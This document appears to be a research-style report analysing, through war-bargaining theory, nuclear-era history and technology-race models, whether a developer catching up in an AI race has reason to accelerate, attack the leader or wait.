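# A catching-up AI developer's incentives to accelerate, attack or wait

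## The follower's choice and the logic of waiting

Many politicians and executives describe the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans, might follow soon after. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that at most one side can win such a race and that nobody can guarantee which.

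The developer with the most capable AI at a given time, whether a company or a state, is the leader, and any developer behind it is a follower. The gap is the distance between them, measured in months or in a model's units of capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a moratorium on superintelligence, calls them the Frontrunner and the Laggard. A follower whose gap is shrinking is a catching-up developer, and it has four broad options. It can accelerate by developing or deploying faster than planned, usually by spending more or doing less safety work. It can attack the leader's project, by force or by sabotage. It can carry on as before, or it can slow down or pause.

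A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to worsen, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the two. For example, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "pre-emptive" for a war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, which is preventive by these definitions. Economists use "preemption game" for a contest over who moves first, such as who deploys first, that involves no attack.

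A follower's incentives depend as much on whether it expects the gap to narrow or widen as on the gap's current size. A follower that has cut its gap from eighteen months to six gains by waiting if it expects to draw level next year. If it instead expects the leader to make a breakthrough in the spring and pull far ahead, its incentives are nearly the opposite, even though its record is the same, because it expects to fall further behind.

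### The commitment problem

The standard account of those incentives comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight, given that war is destructive and two such states should always be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off. If one side has a 70% chance of winning, for example, a 70–30 split gives each side roughly what it could expect from fighting, without the deaths and destruction.

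Fearon's answer has two main parts. States may misjudge each other because they hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, since bluffing can win a better deal. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can enforce it. A commitment is credible if keeping it will be in the maker's interest or breaking it will be impossible.

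Preventive war is a commitment problem of this kind. A rising state wants to be left alone while it is weak and would promise moderation in return, but the declining state knows that its rival can demand more once it is strong. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not expect an attack. He gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who watched Russian military power grow. A Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

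Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, put the condition more generally. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the two sides together save by not fighting. Slow shifts leave room for compensation along the way, unlike large, sudden ones. In Powell's version of preventive war, fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. For very patient states, if that fraction is a tenth, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the probability of victory is enough to cause war. If it is a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points.

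So the side that expects to decline has the motive to attack, and the rising side has reason to wait. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy proposed that the motive grows with the speed of the expected decline, how much weaker than its rival the state expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is. The first two factors barely apply to a developer that really is catching up.

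### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers, based on Fearon's model, shows how far apart these positions are. Two developers, treated as states, divide a prize worth 1 in every period. They discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per period, so the prize is worth 10 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and the fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

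If a follower's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and will be 0.5 in the next period, attacking now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.1, or 2.9. Waiting is worth at least 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.1), or 4.41, which is the value of getting nothing this period and fighting in the next. Waiting is therefore much better, provided that the leader leaves the follower alone in the meantime.

Now suppose the same follower expects its chance of victory to fall from 0.3 to 0.05. Attacking now is still worth 2.9. The most the leader can offer for peace is the whole prize this period, plus a later share just large enough to keep the follower from fighting then. That later share is small because the follower would have only a 5% chance of victory. The offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 − 0.1) = 1.36, which is less than 2.9, so the follower attacks.

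A permanent 30–70 split would give the follower 3 and the leader 7, while war gives them 2.9 and 6.9, so both would accept the split. But the follower can foresee that in the next period the leader could cut the follower's share from 0.30 to 0.04 without provoking a war.

The leader in the first case faces the same problem with the roles reversed. Its chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 as the follower catches up. Attacking is worth 6.9 to the leader, more than the 5.41 it would get from the best peace the follower can credibly promise.

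| Who decides | Chance of winning, now and later | Cost of fighting | Value of attacking now | Value of not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower that is gaining | 0.3, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | at least 4.41 |
| Follower about to fall behind | 0.3, then 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.9 | at most 1.36 |
| Leader being caught | 0.7, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.9 | at most 5.41 |
| Follower about to fall behind | 0.3, then 0.05 | 3 | 0 | at most 1 |
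| Leader being caught | 0.7, then 0.5 | 3 | 4 | at most 2.8 |

In the last two rows, war is more damaging and reduces each side's payoff by 3. A follower about to fall behind then gains nothing by attacking and may get up to 1 by keeping the peace, so it no longer has a motive to attack. The leader still prefers to attack, for a payoff of 4 rather than 2.8, because it has more to protect and a better chance of protecting it.

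That last result depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands, so the declining side gets only what it could win by fighting. In Powell's the declining side makes the offers, so it can keep whatever the rising side would rather give up than fight over. On Powell's assumption, the leader's best peace is worth 5.59 at the low cost of war, still less than attacking, but 8.2 at a cost of 3, far more than the 4 it gets from war. Both leader and follower would then lose their motive at a cost of roughly 0.8. Nobody knows who would set the terms between two AI powers, so the safer conclusion is that decline creates the motive and a higher cost of war weakens it.

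In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a compatible judgement by a different method. They think war over AGI is unlikely, and more likely to be fought to keep a monopoly than to prevent one.

In this example, waiting only means not attacking. The follower can still accelerate while it waits, and faster progress makes its later position more valuable. But it also worsens the leader's prospects, which gives the leader more reason to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state can therefore have reason to limit its own new strength. If the follower could hold its future chance of winning to one third instead of one half, the leader would no longer gain by attacking at the low cost. The follower would then get about 3.1, which is more than the 2.9 it gets from war but well below the 4.41 it could get from an undisturbed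 rise. The follower therefore has reason to slow down only if it takes the threat of attack seriously and the leader can see that it has slowed.

Companies fit the model less well than states do. A company has no army, so its version of an attack would be sabotage. Two companies in one country are also subject to courts that can enforce a contract between them, while the states in Fearon's model have no such courts.

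### When a gaining follower may still act

A follower that is gaining today can still expect the leader to pull away, usually because AI may speed up AI research. If the leader's systems help build better systems, which then do the same, a gap of a few months could become impossible to close. The follower's odds would then follow the pattern in the second row of the table.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models when an economic lead grows into dominance and when it wears away. Two economies differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In some simulations, diffusion and investment frictions erode the lead. In others, the leader learns from wider use how to improve its AI, or spends its profits on more hardware, and a modest lead grows into dominance even without AI that improves itself. Sytsma finds that a follower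 gains much more from intervening economically while the gap is small, and that a lead driven by self-improving AI is hard to stop once under way. Because the interventions are economic, the finding supports accelerating early much more than it supports a physical attack. The model also assumes AGI that people can deploy reliably, with no accidents or loss of control.

Many arguments for attack rest on a fear of something stronger than economic dominance. Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes him, he meant technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from any present or future attack. A useful working definition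 is therefore a lead that lets its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. If the leader gained such an advantage in the example, the follower's later chance of winning would fall to zero, leaving it with at most the 1 it receives today.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War. But that coalition defeated a single country that had no nuclear weapons, which is much easier than dominating every other country. Fearon doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that no state could test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that the defender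 could respond with decoys, dispersal and other means of delivery. If he is right, a follower with a secure nuclear arsenal cannot fall as far as it does in the second row of the table, and war would still be ruinous for both sides.

A follower's beliefs may matter more than the facts. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could prompt preventive action even if such a strike is not technically feasible. This mistake is easy to make about AI, because satellites can count data centres but cannot show what runs inside them. But uncertainty can also calm a follower. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States might reassure its rivals, treats a rival who is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it as the hardest case. It considers rivals who are unsure of this more realistic.

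A gaining follower may also attack because it expects the leader to, and the example has shown that the leader has a motive. But this expectation justifies striking first only if doing so improves the follower's chance of winning. If that chance is 0.3 whoever starts the war, the follower gets 2.9 either way and loses nothing by waiting to see whether the attack comes.

Suppose striking first does give an advantage, so that the follower wins with probability 0.35 if it strikes first and 0.25 if the leader does. Striking is then worth 3.4 to the follower and being struck is worth 2.4, while waiting without being attacked is still worth at least 4.41. The follower should therefore strike only if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. Fearon shows that a large enough first-strike advantage can rule out any stable peace, but he doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. He notes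 that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first did not reason that way.

Sabotaging the leader's training run also has a practical drawback, because it gives the leader a reason to retaliate while leaving its missiles and hackers in place. A follower that fears attack may do better to harden and hide its own facilities, two of the defences Mueller lists.

### Where AI departs from a zero-sum contest

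In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain equals the other's loss. Donald Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, treats AI as roughly zero-sum. The worked example is not strictly zero-sum, since war reduces the total the two sides share from 10 to 9.8. Real AI competition differs from a zero-sum contest in at least three other ways, each of which changes what a follower should do.

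One is shared catastrophe risk, the chance that an AI accident or a loss of control ruins every competitor, whoever caused it. Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence might end up ruling in place of any state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* accordingly allows the costs of winning to exceed the benefits, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding such risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. Given this risk, a follower that cuts safety work to close the gap also endangers itself. But the same risk gives a follower that thinks the leader is reckless another reason to want the leader stopped.

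Medicines, cheaper goods and scientific results can also reach people outside the country that produced them, and when they do, coming second is worth more than nothing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a share in the leader's abundance would be far more attractive than risking nuclear war, if the follower could count on receiving it. In the example with the low cost of war, benefits worth about 0.17 in every later period would make peace as good as attacking for the follower about to fall behind, provided that war would cut them off. The leader must be unable or unwilling to withhold these benefits; otherwise the commitment problem returns.

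A follower can often copy cheaply what the leader spent heavily to discover, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to show in January 2025 with its model R1. A companion post to Sytsma's report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cautions that a follower can catch up in capability without catching up economically. Still, when imitation is possible, a follower loses less by waiting and the leader is less likely to keep its lead permanently. Espionage could have the same effect. This puts the leader in the position of the declining state, because its advantage shrinks as its discoveries leak.

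## The Soviet bomb and Pearl Harbor: one follower waited, another struck

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one for the next four years. The Soviet Union was the follower. It spent heavily to close the gap and caught up in 1949, partly by copying, without attacking the United States. Japan was also weaker than the United States in 1941, but its leaders expected to fall further behind and chose war.

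### The Soviet crash programme

Soviet scientists learned early that they were behind. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Soviet intelligence also obtained the Maud Report, a secret British study that had found a bomb was feasible.

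Stalin approved only a small project. In 1944 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, told the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that work abroad had reached a scale never seen in the history of science, while the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944).

Stalin's priorities changed only after the United States had built the bomb. When President Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin seemed uninterested, but according to the Nuclear Museum he privately told his advisers to "hurry things up". On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put Beria in charge of a special committee on the bomb. The historian Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet project was a crash programme from then on.

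Stalin wanted speed more than economy or polish. Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov, lead scientist* (1946) records a meeting that January at which Stalin told the scientists to work "on a Russian scale", avoid cheap methods and build quickly and crudely. In June, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), translated by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, required the design bureau to submit a plutonium bomb for testing by 1 January 1948 and a uranium bomb five months later. To save time, the government let the builders start before anyone had approved a plan or a cost estimate. Haste also did lasting harm. At the Mayak plant in the Urals, which made the plutonium, workers received heavy doses of radiation, and from 1949 the plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river.

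Spies saved the project a good deal of research. The planned plutonium bomb was a copy of the American one, and Kurchatov wrote that espionage had given his team very important guidelines. Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view that the stolen secrets saved months or even years, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. In 2019 historians identified a fourth spy inside the American project, Oscar Seborer (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). But even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union still needed a vast industrial effort to obtain uranium and build a reactor, and it would probably have had a bomb within a few more years without any spying.

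The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. This was twenty months after the Soviet government's deadline but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. The CIA's mistake may have made the Soviet Union safer while it was catching up, because a leader that believes its rival is years behind has less reason to strike immediately.

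The competition continued after the test. By Holloway's account, the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a third bomb only at the end of December 1949. A month later Truman announced that the United States would develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union matched it three years later. By catching up, the follower had given the leader a reason to accelerate, though it lagged by less time on the hydrogen bomb than it had on the atomic bomb.

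### Why the United States did not strike first

The United States had the motive for a preventive attack because it was the declining side, facing the loss of its nuclear monopoly as the Soviet Union caught up. The idea became widespread after 1945, according to the military historian Gentile, but it clashed with a strong American belief that the country should never strike first, so leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it.

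American planners also doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs built that judgement into the war plan they approved in December. They expected Soviet armies to overrun much of Western Europe, after which the Allies would have to fight their way back, much as they had in 1944–45. This threat to Western Europe gave Stalin a deterrent before he had a bomb.

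After the Soviet test, officials considered preventive war again. In April 1950 the government paper NSC 68 predicted that Soviet forces would be capable of a surprise nuclear strike by 1954 or 1955. It nevertheless rejected preventive war and called for a rapid military build-up instead. It considered it doubtful that atomic bombing alone would force a surrender, and said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace that August, the administration disowned his remarks within days. In January 1955 President Eisenhower adopted a security policy, NSC 5501, that formally ruled out preventive war.

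American officials had a similar debate over China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that President Kennedy and his advisers seriously explored an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department completed a study of the options, which included American bombing and a parachute drop of about 100 saboteurs from Taiwan. He concluded that the United States might not know where all the targets were, that a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He had also argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, which left less to gain from preventing it. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather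 than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

### Japan's expected decline

Japan had been at war in China since 1937. In July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. American officials applied the freeze so strictly that it became an oil embargo. Japan bought roughly 80% of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last about two years, or less if it entered a wider war.

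Japan's naval position was also about to worsen. In July 1940 Congress had authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70%, with most of the new ships due from 1943 onwards. Historians usually report that Japanese planners put their own fleet at about 70% of the American one in late 1941, and expected that ratio to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

The embargo turned a gradual decline in Japan's chance of victory into a sudden one. If, as a rough approximation, each side's chance equals its share of the two fleets combined, Japan's falls from 41% in 1941 to 39%, 33% and 23% in the next three years. No single year's drop reaches the 11 points that cause war in Powell's model when fighting destroys a tenth of the prize. Without oil, however, the fleet could not sail, and Japan's chance would fall from 41% to almost nothing in about two years. Japan's real odds depended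 on far more than ships and were surely worse than these.

In late November 1941 the United States offered to restore trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Accepting would have left Japan dependent on a supplier that had just cut it off and would soon have a much larger navy. This was a commitment problem, since nothing would have stopped the United States from making new demands in 1944. Japan's army was another obstacle, because it had spent four years fighting in China and refused to give up its gains. Japan could have slowed its decline by withdrawing, so it is an imperfect example of a state that had to fight or decline.

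Japan's leaders planned to disable the American fleet, seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and hold out until the Americans tired of the war. They did not expect to crush the United States. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

The attack on 7 December did not stop the decline that had prompted it. It sank or damaged ships at anchor but left the shipyards on the American mainland untouched, so the building programme went ahead. Six of the eight battleships in the harbour later returned to service.

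### What separated the two decisions

| | Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | Japan, 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trend | Gap closing, with a bomb of its own a few years away | Shrinking share of naval power and dwindling oil |
| Chance that an attack would succeed | Very low, as few Soviet aircraft could reach American plants even one way | Good in the opening months, poor in a long war |
| Cost of attacking | War with the only nuclear power, soon after losing about 27 million people | War with a far larger economy, weighed against giving up an empire |
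| Trust in American promises | Low, but the Soviet Union could wait without relying on them | Low, and peace would have meant relying on them for oil |

Both cases involved mistrust. In 1946 the Soviet Union and the United States discussed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, but Stalin did not need to attack, because he could build his own bomb. Japan, by contrast, could not produce enough oil or ships at home to replace what it was about to lose.

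The other three factors all favoured waiting in the Soviet case, so the two countries' choices alone can't show which mattered most, but the American debates help. The United States expected its advantage over the Soviet Union to shrink, yet it did not attack, because its leaders expected heavy losses and thought success unlikely. It also remained the stronger power, so it could accept the outcome of waiting, while Japan's leaders thought they could not.

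If the Soviet case is a guide, a catching-up developer has reason to accelerate and to avoid a fight with the leader, but it may still be very difficult to deal with while it waits. Holloway finds that the American bomb made Stalin cautious about war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness.

### How AI changes the lessons

A nuclear test leaves physical evidence. American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive traces of the 1949 Soviet test. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes this detection and argues that AI progress is much harder to judge, citing the surprise over DeepSeek. Public releases give a rough idea of a rival's position, but a developer can keep its best model private.

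The contrast is limited, because intelligence about nuclear progress was often poor too. In late August 1964, American analysts could see a test tower in satellite photographs of China's test site, but they predicted that the test would come after the end of the year. The test took place seven weeks after their prediction. They had assumed that China would use plutonium and didn't know that it had already enriched enough uranium. An AI follower may similarly misjudge a leader's progress, and accelerate in response to a breakthrough that has not happened or wait too long because it has not noticed one.

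Copying is also easier with software. Soviet spies obtained a design that took years of industrial work to turn into a bomb, but a thief who copies a finished AI model can run it at once with enough suitable chips. Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, cites the arrest of a Chinese national over AI code taken from Google and predicts that AI laboratories will become the top target of every intelligence agency. The code in that case was not a finished model, and even a stolen model would only bring the thief level with the leader on the day of the theft. Without the chips and skill to train a successor, the thief would fall behind again. Still, a follower that can steal the leader's work has less reason to sabotage the leader's project, because sabotage would destroy something the follower hopes to copy.

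Finally, nobody agrees on where an AI race ends. AGI has no test as clear as an atomic explosion, which everyone could recognise even if it proved to be only one stage of a longer competition. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis, and their advice depended on how they defined AGI. Without a clear finish line, a follower has some reason to keep going, because what looks like defeat may only be a setback, but it also cannot be sure it still has time to wait. A follower that fears a decisive breakthrough would have to guess when it might come, whereas Japan's planners had a date by which their oil would run out.

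### RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) apply the 1941 analogy directly to AI. They describe eight possible futures, which they revised after interviewing 26 AI researchers and experts on geopolitics. They chose the futures for their impact and do not claim that any is likely.

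In the "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario, China sees a growing American lead in AI as a military threat. American forces are changing, and restrictions on advanced chips are hurting China's economy. Its leaders come to fear economic strangulation, a loss of control at home and permanent inferiority. They respond drastically, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan by force, and the conflict could escalate out of control. Pavel and colleagues compare China's motives with Japan's before Pearl Harbor. They call such an attack "preemptive", but it would be preventive as this report uses the term.

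The analogy therefore assumes that China is falling behind and believes it can't recover. If China were closing the gap, it would be more like the Soviet Union in 1946, with a reason to protect its progress from a war. Pavel and colleagues stress that perception could matter more than actual capabilities, so even a China that was catching up might act like Japan if its leaders wrongly believed it was falling behind.

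The scenario also assumes that controlling a few key points in the AI supply chain is enough to hold back a rival. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, in which case AGI would probably spread to many countries and the scenario would become less likely. Pearl Harbor supports their caution. An attack that leaves the leader able to keep building gains the attacker little time, and taking a supplier's territory does not guarantee that its factories will keep working.

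Pavel and colleagues also note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and is deeply tied into the world economy. Either could restrain its leaders, though perhaps not if they saw AGI as decisive for national power. If Fearon is right about secure arsenals, nuclear weapons also limit how far China could fall, a protection Japan would not have had once its oil ran out.

Their other examples give less support to the idea that a follower would attack. They cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. In both cases, much stronger states acted against weaker ones to stop them from gaining a weapon. These are precedents for a leader attacking a follower, the danger the Soviet Union and China faced while they built their bombs.

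## Technology-race models: when a follower gives up, keeps pace or cuts corners

Stalin decided to catch up almost regardless of expense, but most followers have to ask whether catching up is worth the money. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980 with models of patent races, in which several firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes the reward. Other researchers have since adapted these models to AI by adding the risk of an accident. None of the models below includes the option to attack, but they help explain when a follower should keep racing or drop out, and when it will be tempted to skimp on safety.

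### Does the leader or the challenger try harder?

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year from its product, and a better product would earn its only seller 12 a year and make the old one worthless. The firm would gain 2 a year by inventing the better product, while a challenger with no product would gain 12. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the established firm would mostly be replacing its own profits.

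*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) builds this effect into a race where the timing of the discovery is uncertain, but spending more brings it sooner on average. If the new product would take over enough of the market, the established firm spends less than the challenger, because its own research would hasten the end of the profits it already earns.

Gilbert and Newbery (1982) had come to the opposite conclusion in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*. In their model the highest bidder for an invention is certain to get it, so the established firm must outbid the challenger or share the market. Suppose the established firm earns 12 a year if it keeps the market, while sharing would leave it with 4 and the challenger with 5. The established firm then has 8 a year to lose and the challenger has only 5 to gain, so the established firm outbids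 the challenger. It may even buy a patent that it never uses.

AI resembles Reinganum's case in that nobody knows when a breakthrough will come. But a leading AI developer can't protect today's profits for long by holding back if its rivals are about to release something better, so the replacement effect is probably weaker in AI than in an industry where a product sells for decades.

### When a follower drops out

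*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) adds a gap that grows or shrinks as the firms work, which neither of the previous models includes. If progress is steady and each firm can see what the other is doing, even a small lead can decide the race. The leader can match any effort the follower makes and still finish first, so the follower drops out rather than spend money on a race it is sure to lose. The leader can then slow down.

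The follower stays in the race if it has some way to overtake the leader, which could be progress that the leader notices too late or a lucky discovery. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied a race in which every step depends partly on chance. In their model, the leader generally spends more than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together. A follower that is catching up should therefore expect the leader to speed up in response, as the United States did with the hydrogen bomb.

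Lerner (1997) tested some of these ideas in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, using data on disk drive makers from 1971 to 1988. He measured a firm's distance from the leader by how densely its drives stored data. Firms behind the leader were more likely than the leader to introduce improved drives, which fits Reinganum's prediction better than Gilbert and Newbery's.

The finding is some evidence that followers don't easily give up, but it only partly applies to AI. A trailing disk drive maker could improve its product by copying what the leader had done, which is easier than inventing something new. An AI follower can often do the same. But no disk drive maker could expect a permanent advantage from winning a round, so a firm that lost one could always try again in the next.

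### What a close follower does to the leader's safety

Losing a patent race costs money, but an AI race could also end in an accident that harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In their model, each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0, when it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

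Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of just under 0.4 at best. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4, since the leader's AI will work with probability 0.8 and the follower will then get 0.5. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but it would overtake if the leader were any more careful. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

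In this model the follower always loses, but the leader is less than fully careful because the follower might cut corners. If the gap narrows from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. The follower's expected payoff also falls, from 0.4 to 0.2. Partly catching up therefore leaves both teams worse off, although the follower would gain if it could overtake.

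With less enmity, the leader can afford to be more careful. The amount the teams know about each other also matters, as the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues show for two teams and a µ of 2:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

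A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would improve that chance too little to justify the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weaker. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close, which happens more often than a weak team facing a weaker rival. The order of the last two rows can reverse if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with taking risks.

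### Whether a follower should know how far behind it is

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the higher score always wins, so a tiny advantage is as good as a large one. Real research involves more luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the side with the lower score win some of the time. How often this happens depends on "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead in performance improves a side's chance of winning.

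If decisiveness is 2 in their formula, a follower whose score is 0.2 behind has a 40% chance of winning. If decisiveness is 20, its chance is only 2%. If the leader didn't respond, cutting safety by 0.2 would bring the follower level and raise its chance to 50% in both cases. That is a gain of 10 percentage points when decisiveness is 2 and 48 when it is 20, so the follower has a far stronger incentive to cut corners in the more decisive race.

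Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also qualify the earlier warning about information. When two sides learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are close and race harder, or that they are far apart and compete less. The first effect outweighs the second only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous once decisiveness reaches about 6, and safer below that.

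Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate their model, not to test it. In October 1957 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had been acting like a follower when it was the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims, but that is hard to believe, given how much the United States feared Soviet power.

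A leader in a decisive AI race might therefore have reason to hide how close its follower is. In a less decisive race, both developers might be safer if a distant follower knew how far behind it was. Nobody knows how decisive an AI race would be. That depends on whether a slight lead at the right moment would bring a lasting advantage, which is essentially the question of decisive strategic advantage.

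Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own system. Each side then takes less care, because it bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. These races resemble AI development more closely, since a follower usually deploys its systems too.

### A follower that can wait

In these models each side chooses only once, but a real follower can wait, see whether it catches up and then choose again. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper marked preliminary, models two states that decide in every period whether to deploy a new technology or wait until they understand it better.

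Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. At the end of each period it may move up a level, so a follower can catch up with the leader or overtake it. A state that deploys may win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which again measures enmity but is always less than 1.

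A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a follower would deploy risky technology. The follower has one chance to deploy before the leader finishes, and it is sure to lose if it waits. Its technology has a 40% chance of winning the race, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of doing nothing, in which case the follower still loses. A disaster has a harm of 1 to the follower. If losing has a harm of 0.8, deploying has an expected harm of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.8 from waiting, so the follower deploys. If losing has a harm of only 0.1, deploying has an expected harm of 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 from waiting, so the follower waits.

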